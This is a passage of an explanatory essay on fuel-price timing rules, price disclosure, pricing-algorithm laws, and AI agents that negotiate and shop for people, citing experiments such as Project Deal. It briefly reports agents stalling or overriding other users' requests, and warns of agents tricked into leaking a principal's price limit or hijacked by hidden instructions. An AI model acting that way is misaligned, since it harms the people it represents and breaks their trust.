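Austria chose a milder rule. It has limited petrol stations to one price increase a day since 2009, according to tuenews' *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day* (2026). Since 2011 stations have had to make that increase at noon, but they can cut prices at any time. A driver who checks a station's price in the morning will therefore pay no more than that if she arrives before noon.

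The rule still lets a program match a rival's price cut within minutes, and such fast matching makes cutting prices pointless.

Stations also have a reason to start high if they can't raise a low price until the next day. Suppose a station's costs are 150 cents a litre at noon and may rise to 156 by evening. If it could change its price freely, it would charge 160 at noon and 166 if costs rose. Under the rule, a price of 160 could leave it with a margin of only four cents until the next noon. It may therefore prefer to start at 165 and lower the price later, and if its rivals think the same way, none of them will rush to cut prices.

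Martin Obradovits described another drawback in a 2014 model of two stations and two periods. In the model, the stations rearrange their prices over time so that total expected profit stays the same. Some drivers wait for the cheaper period, and because waiting is a nuisance, drivers as a group end up worse off.

In *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) judge from two Austrian studies that the rule's effect on average prices is unclear. One of these studies, by Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021), used a synthetic control, which compares a country with a weighted mixture of others whose prices had moved in much the same way before the rule.

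### Germany's noon rule

Germany copied the Austrian rule in 2026, after the war in Iran pushed up fuel prices. Until then, stations could change prices as often as they wished, and did so 22 times a day on average, according to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, a briefing from the Bundestag's research service.

Since 1 April, the *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) has allowed stations to raise the price of petrol or diesel only once per calendar day, at 12 noon. The law also binds companies that dictate prices to the stations that sell their fuel. A station that breaks the rule, even through carelessness, risks a fine of up to €100,000. The economics ministry must report on the law after its first year.

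Jung and colleagues compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began. They subtracted taxes and wholesale costs from each price and adjusted for weekdays and holidays. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* instead used a statistical model to estimate the rule's effect on the prices drivers paid.

| Early estimate, in cents a litre | Petrol | Diesel |
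|---|---|---|
| Change in stations' margins (Jung and colleagues) | Up 5.7 | Up 2.3, but possibly zero |
| Change in pump prices (*Bayesian Causal Estimation*) | Up nearly 5 | No discernible effect |

A margin increase of 5.7 cents per litre adds about €3.40, including value-added tax, to the cost of 50 litres of petrol. The diesel estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of almost three cents to a rise of about seven.

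The rule began at every German station on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison. It also began a month into an oil crisis and just before Easter. Jung and colleagues found that the increase in petrol margins peaked at about eight cents in the first week and then settled slightly below six. But the government told the Bundestag that the gap between pump and wholesale prices fell sharply after 8 April, to roughly its level at the end of March. There is therefore fairly good evidence that petrol margins rose in early April, but only weak evidence that they stayed higher.

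The rule made prices easier to follow. An average day used to have seven or eight price peaks and now has one. Fuel is cheapest between about 7 a.m. and noon, and most expensive between noon and 4 p.m.

The price difference between those hours has become large. Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* cites figures from the motoring club ADAC showing that, on an average day, the highest price exceeded the lowest by a record 14.6 cents a litre for E10 petrol and 18.4 cents for diesel. On 50 litres of E10, that is €7.30. A commuter who can fill up before work may save money, but a courier who runs low at one o'clock no longer gets another chance at a low price within a few hours, as he would have before the rule.

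Few people defend the rule now. By September ADAC wanted it abolished (dpa-AFX's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen*, 2026), although the club accepted that the rule had greatly reduced the number of price changes. Schleswig-Holstein had also taken the matter to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. About two-thirds of the independent stations in a trade association's survey wanted the rule gone too, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend*. This is odd because Jung and colleagues found the largest margin increases among small and independent brands. Perhaps these stations fared differently after the first two weeks, or perhaps the rule was more trouble than the extra margin was worth. Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the federal cartel office has recorded many departures from the rule and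 that the states are examining them.

On 2 December 2026, the German cabinet went further and approved a temporary price cap, which parliament has yet to debate. According to Bukold's *Kabinettsbeschluss* (2026), officials would set the cap every working day by adding a fixed margin (15.3 cents a litre for ordinary petrol) and value-added tax to the average wholesale price over the past seven days. The new cap would apply from noon the next day and would be 35 cents higher at motorway stations. The scheme would run from January to the end of March 2027, and the government could extend it to the end of that year.

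Unlike the noon rule, the cap would help the courier at one o'clock. Bukold expects it to reduce the midday price jump on many days, usually by a few cents, but also expects stations to respond by lowering their prices more slowly in the afternoon. Ralf Dewenter, an economist interviewed in *Spritpreisdeckel verabschiedet* (Koch, 2026), points out that the state finances the current fuel tax discount, whereas a cap would in some circumstances make companies give up part of their margin.

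### Who reads the price list

A government can also leave sellers free to change prices and simply publish them. Studies of this approach point in different directions.

In 2012, Chile required filling stations to report their prices to a public website, introducing the rule one region at a time. This let the economist Fernando Luco compare regions where disclosure had begun with regions where it had not yet begun. In a 2019 study, he found that disclosure raised margins by 9 percent on average. The increase was smaller where more people looked up prices.

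Germany began publishing every petrol station's prices in a database in 2013. Felix Montag, Alina Sagimuldina and Christoph Winter compared German stations with French ones and found that margins fell by about 13 percent. Local radio reports about cheap petrol stations strengthened the effect. But an earlier study by Dewenter and two colleagues found that the database had raised prices.

The results from Chile and Germany are compatible if the effect of a public price list depends on whether drivers or stations learn more from it. Stations that already watch one another closely learn little from the list, so it mainly helps drivers. If stations don't watch one another closely and few drivers use the list, it mainly helps the stations. Melbourne, where few drivers used the new apps and prices hardly changed, is an intermediate case.

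Jung and colleagues note that Austria's official price service shows only the cheaper half of stations, whereas Germany's shows all of them. The Austrian design favours drivers. A station that raises its price may drop off the list and lose the customers who rely on it, and its rivals can't use the list to check whether the more expensive stations have raised their prices together. Stations can still send someone to read their rivals' signs, so hiding the higher prices makes coordination more laborious but doesn't prevent it.

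### Laws aimed at the software

Some American states have passed laws about what pricing algorithms may use and who may share them, but have not restricted how fast prices can change.

New York requires businesses to notify customers whenever an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. The notice must read "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", and businesses that omit it risk a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the state was forcing shops to speak. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, and the law took effect the following month.

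A shopper learns from the notice that her price was set using personal data, but not which data the shop used or what other shoppers would pay, so she can't tell whether she got a discount or a surcharge. The law also doesn't cover price differences that aren't based on personal data. Instacart would not have had to give notice if it varied its grocery prices at random, as it maintained.

New York's law on rents, in force since December 2025, goes beyond disclosure and bans software that collects rents or lease terms from several landlords, processes them and recommends what to charge. Landlords can also break the law by knowingly or recklessly using such software to set rents. Unlike RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, the law makes no exception for older data, and it covers public data too. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that a recommendation is speech and that the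 state can't ban advice based on lawful information.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry but forbids less. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. Businesses may not use one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and nobody may coerce a business into adopting the price it recommends. A software supplier that suggests $1,600 for an apartment is probably safe if there is no such agreement, but not if it punishes landlords who charge $1,500. The law also makes it easier for any price-fixing lawsuit to survive its first stage, when plaintiffs rarely have access to the software.

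In August 2025, a federal appeals court held in a case about Las Vegas Strip hotels that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The ruling showed why states might want their own rules. California's law leaves much of that conduct legal, but New York's bans landlords from using such software to set rents if it pools their data. Neither law would cover two programs that separately learned not to undercut each other, or a fast seller whose own program tracks a slower rival's prices.

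### What each rule does for participation

These rules meet some of the four tests of participation better than others. Only FuelWatch does much to help new owners enter the market, because it lets someone who sets prices by hand run a station without being outpaced by automated rivals.

| Rule | Tests it mainly serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FuelWatch | Entry and terms for sellers, understanding for drivers | Rivals see every price too |
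| Austrian and German noon rules | Understanding, and time to leave for a cheaper station before the price can rise | Drivers who must buy after noon may pay more |
| Public price data | Understanding and leaving | Helps sellers more if few people look |
| Germany's planned price cap | None directly, though it limits how bad the terms can get | Wholesale prices and refiners' profits stay outside it |
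| New York's notice | Understanding | Shoppers can't see what others pay |
| New York's rent law and California's law | Leaving, by making the next landlord or shop more likely to be a real competitor | Separate programs can still keep prices high |

A government could combine some of these rules. If FuelWatch's website had shown only the cheaper half of stations, as Austria's does, BP would have found it harder to tell who had followed it on a Thursday. The site would still have helped drivers nearly as much, since those looking for cheap fuel don't need the more expensive half of the list.

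## AI agents that trade on people's behalf

A market can give every shopper and small seller their own software instead of slowing the sellers' software. An AI agent can search, haggle and pay on behalf of a person, called its principal, about as fast as the programs on the other side. Advertisers already use software to place their bids, but an agent built on a language model can also write to a stranger about a second-hand bicycle and agree on a price.

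Delegation can remove much of people's speed disadvantage, since an agent can answer a seller within seconds while the person it acts for is asleep. But the other side may have a better agent, the person's own agent may represent their wishes only roughly, and the person may not be able to tell a good deal from a bad one. Researchers have begun to measure these problems, though mostly with their own colleagues, small sums or simulated customers.

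### High-frequency negotiation

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that personal agents could lead to what they call high-frequency negotiation. Everyone would want an agent that bargains more often than other people's, so the pace of bargaining would keep rising, much as the pace of trading did on stock exchanges.

In one example, two travellers want the same room on the same date. Their agents compare how much each traveller cares about the beach, the gym and public transport. One agent gives up the room in return for a payment in a currency for agents, which it can spend on something its traveller cares about more. Few people would bother to negotiate over something so small, but thousands of these deals could leave both travellers better off.

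A small difference in skill between agents could also add up over thousands of deals. Suppose a stronger agent earns its user an extra five cents per negotiation at someone else's expense. Over ten negotiations a year, the gain is a negligible 50 cents. If agents renegotiate phone contracts, deliveries and electricity 20 times a day, it is $365 a year. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and others in which more capable models got better deals for their users.

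They also fear that a crash among agents could spread to the rest of the economy, as the 2010 flash crash spread from futures to shares. A separate currency might contain the damage, but only if there were limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. Some exchange would still have to be possible for agents to book a real hotel room with it.

AI agents that negotiate are only partly comparable to high-frequency traders. A trader who snipes outdated quotes wins by arriving first, but a negotiating agent can also win by knowing more or arguing better. Slowing every agent down would therefore do little for the owner of a weak one.

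It is unclear how soon this will happen. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become agent-only because agents are faster or cheaper than people. Professional traders, who have an obvious stake in the outcome, are more doubtful. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

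### The first offer to arrive

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft Research project, found that agents made speed matter more, even though a program can easily read a hundred offers. In its simulated market, customers' agents look for a restaurant or a home contractor, and businesses' agents reply with offers. The researchers invented the customers' needs and the businesses' prices, so they could work out how good each deal was.

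Every model tested favoured the first offer it received, so strongly that replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A restaurant owner who answers messages between courses would lose customers to a rival's program even if her food was cheaper and the customers were in no hurry. Stock exchanges reward speed through a rule called price-time priority, but here the advantage came from how the customers' own agents chose.

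Suppose three restaurants offer the same dinner for $20, $18 and $15, and a customer's agent accepts the first offer it receives. The market could hold all offers for ten minutes and then shuffle them, which would give a slow owner the same one-in-three chance of making the sale as her rivals. But the customer would pay $17.67 on average, while an agent that compared all three offers would get the dinner for $15.

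The models in the experiment are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The market also had no human traders. Its designers say researchers could extend it to let users choose between making their own trades and sending an agent, which would show more directly how much they lose by being slow.

### A stronger agent on the other side

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee spent less than ten minutes telling the company's model Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what prices they had in mind. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then haggled on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

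Anthropic had secretly run three more copies of the market in parallel. In two of the four markets, Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Across these two mixed markets, 44 items were sold once by Opus and once by Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

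| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, which could easily be chance |
| Fairness of a deal, from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The first three rows adjust for differences between people or items. The average item sold for about $20, so the model changed the price by more than 10%.

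If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the price effects almost cancel out. An Opus seller adds $2.68 to the price and an Opus buyer takes off $2.45, so the double upgrade raises the price by only 23 cents. As with faster cables, much of the benefit comes from having something the other side lacks. Opus users also completed more deals, which could benefit both sides, though Haiku users might otherwise have made some of those deals.

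People could not make up for a weaker model by giving it tougher instructions. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. Buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay less. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions to their agents did affect the results.

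The experiment had no market in which employees bargained for themselves, so we can't tell whether Haiku did worse than they would have. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves. If someone values her time at $20 an hour, skipping a 15-minute haggle saves her $5, more than the $3.64 she loses by having the weaker model sell for her. Using Haiku may be sensible, but she can't judge that without knowing what it costs her.

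### Noticing a bad deal

The employees' fairness ratings suggest they didn't know. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bike has no reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65.

Anthropic also showed the participants the results of all four markets, without saying which was real, and asked them to rank what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Some may also have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars, but with only 28 people it is hard to tell.

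Most people would learn very little from their own sales about which model gets better prices. Suppose a seller's prices typically vary by about $15 because of luck and differences between the items. She would have to sell about 270 items with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $3.64 gap, which would take 54 years at ten sales a year. A consumer organisation could find out much sooner by having both models sell the same items, as Anthropic did, because differences between the items would then matter much less. It would have to repeat the test whenever suppliers changed their models.

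### What the agent doesn't know

An agent that negotiates well is of limited use if it doesn't know what the person it represents likes. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent had understood their taste.

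The agents put 61 percent of the 45 possible pairs of ten books in the right order. That is about 27 pairs, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but few people would let someone who knew them so little spend much of their money.

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that studied TSX Alpha, reports that its 201 participants averaged a score of 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Poor representation of their preferences caused 85 percent of the shortfall, or about 0.29 of the 0.34. If the causes simply add up, agents that traded perfectly on the same vague information would have raised the score only to about 0.60, while agents with a perfect representation of people's preferences but no better trading would have raised it to about 0.84.

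Anthropic also re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. But negotiating well was the smaller part of the problem in a swap of free books. Negotiating skill might matter more in a house sale, where both sides know what they want and disagree about the price.

Asking people more questions helps only up to a point. Someone who spends five seconds comparing each of the 45 pairs among ten items finishes in under four minutes. A shop with 1,000 products has 499,500 pairs, which would take almost 700 hours at the same pace. Aldridge argues that the main constraint on market design has moved from speed to how much participants can report about what they want. An agent can guess some of what people don't report, but it may guess badly. One agent in Project Deal bought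 an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. A quick question before the purchase would have prevented this, and there would have been plenty of time to ask it.

The more an agent knows, the more it can reveal to the other side. Suppose a buyer tells her agent she would pay up to $80 for a bike. If the seller's agent tricks it into revealing that limit, she is unlikely to get the bike for $65. Anthropic's report on Project Deal warns of such leaks, and of hidden instructions that make agents do things the people they represent never wanted. People can therefore lose by telling an agent too little, or by telling too much to one that leaks information.

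### Batch auctions with agents

*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that training agents to behave well may not be enough if the market's rules reward something else. An agent that learns by trading in a continuous order book may learn to compete on speed, because speed is profitable there, while one that learns in batch auctions has more reason to offer a better price. The paper does not test this argument experimentally.

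Chen and colleagues wrote down their predictions, then tested part of this idea in a simulation. Their traders bet on whether datasets would come out within 12 days. Each simulated world had up to 60 of these contracts and 30 traders, of whom ten had strong agents, ten had weak agents, and ten were slow traders without agents. The slow traders had only private hints and traded in 30 percent of the rounds. The team compared continuous trading, in which the agents always acted before the slow traders, with a batch auction in each round.

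Suppose a contract pays $1 if a dataset is released, and it trades at 50 cents. Then news makes 80 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance of release. In continuous trading, agents buy until the price reaches 80 cents. A slow trader with a private hint that also favors release then pays 80 cents for a contract worth 80 cents and gains nothing. In a batch auction, she pays the same price as everyone else, perhaps 70 cents, and gains 10 cents.

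Chen and colleagues first used agents that followed formulas. They then had two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, read invented news items and estimate probabilities.

| | Stylised agents | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds | 40 | 6 |
| Slow traders' average profit under batch auctions | Rose from −3.4 to +9.2 | Fell by 0.83 (± 0.63) |
| Market's score for accurate prices, less a penalty for wrongly settled contracts | Rose from 2.53 to 4.69 | Rose by 1.09 (± 0.27) |

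Batch auctions improved the market's score with both stylised agents and Claude models, but they helped slow traders only when the agents were stylised. Chen and colleagues think this is because the Claude models made more moderate estimates and so moved the price less before slow traders could trade. If agents in the example push the price only to 65 cents, a slow trader can still buy at 65 after them, so a batch auction that gives everyone a price near 65 does not help the slow trader.

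Six worlds are too few for a firm conclusion, and Chen and colleagues call that part a pilot. No real people took part in either version. The gain with stylised agents also depends on assuming that agents always go first in continuous trading. The simulation suggests that batch auctions protect slow people mainly from agents that move prices a long way before those people can act.

Under the batch rule, traders whose agents used Sonnet still earned 12.5 more per episode than those whose agents used Haiku, and they were ahead in all six worlds. The gap is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If profits follow a bell curve, a trader with Haiku would beat one with Sonnet about a third of the time, so two friends who compared results once could easily pick the wrong agent.

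The gap between the models shrank to 2.9, give or take 3.9, when the market paid the news-gathering program for every report instead of only for new evidence. Chen and colleagues did not establish why. Paying per report would be a poor way to help people with weak agents, because it also produced a lot of repeated news. In the stylised version, it raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.8 to 2.2 per world.

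Giving people their own agents can create problems even when they aren't competing. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday tasks such as a group food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled or overrode other users' requests. For food orders, it helped to add a sort of speed bump that made agents read their messages before ordering. Sharing one agent is a safer remedy for friends ordering dinner than for competing sellers, because sellers who share a program can face lawsuits, as when tenants sued over the program shared by RealPage's customers.

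### Shops that refuse outside agents

An agent is useful only on websites that allow it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser included an agent that could log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon accused Perplexity of passing the agent off as an ordinary browser and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity replied that a customer should be free to choose her assistant, and that the agent had the same right as she did to use her account.

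On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She thought Amazon was likely to show that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court suspended the order later that month, so the agent could keep shopping. Neither ruling finally decided whether the agent needs Amazon's permission.

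Amazon has some good reasons for wanting control. A faulty agent could order the wrong item or expose a customer's password, and Amazon would probably get the complaint. But it also earns a great deal from sellers who pay for prominent places in its search results, and an agent that ignores those places makes them less valuable. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, including one that buys from other companies' websites.

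eBay has also restricted outside agents. In February 2026, it began to forbid those that place orders without human review, unless they have its permission. Such a rule could have caught the second snowboard. It would also make the customer wait at her screen for the last step, when a rare item might sell to someone else.

If a shop bans outside agents, people can still browse and buy by hand. But if the shop's own agent is the only one that works there, a shopper who uses it relies on a program whose owner profits from what she buys. Suppose the same toaster costs $30 there and $26 elsewhere. The supplier of an independent agent has a reason to have it mention the cheaper one, unless the supplier takes a commission from the first shop. Open access therefore lets shoppers use agents that might serve their interests better, but doesn't guarantee that those agents will.

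Websites could admit outside agents under certain conditions. Chen and colleagues note that the first live agent marketplaces test agents and set rules on registration, how often agents may act and what happens when a deal fails. A shop could require agents to identify themselves and could limit how many pages they open per minute, which would deal with much of the security problem. The same conditions would have to apply to the shop's own agent, or the shop could use registration as another way to keep rivals out.

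Disputes between agents from different companies are harder to settle. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to resolve disputes across platforms. Suppose an agent buys a snowboard its user already owns, and the seller's agent has promised that all sales are final. The user may get a refund if both agents belong to the same platform. If they belong to different companies, each company can blame the other's agent, and the user may spend more time finding someone who can cancel the sale than the agent saved her.
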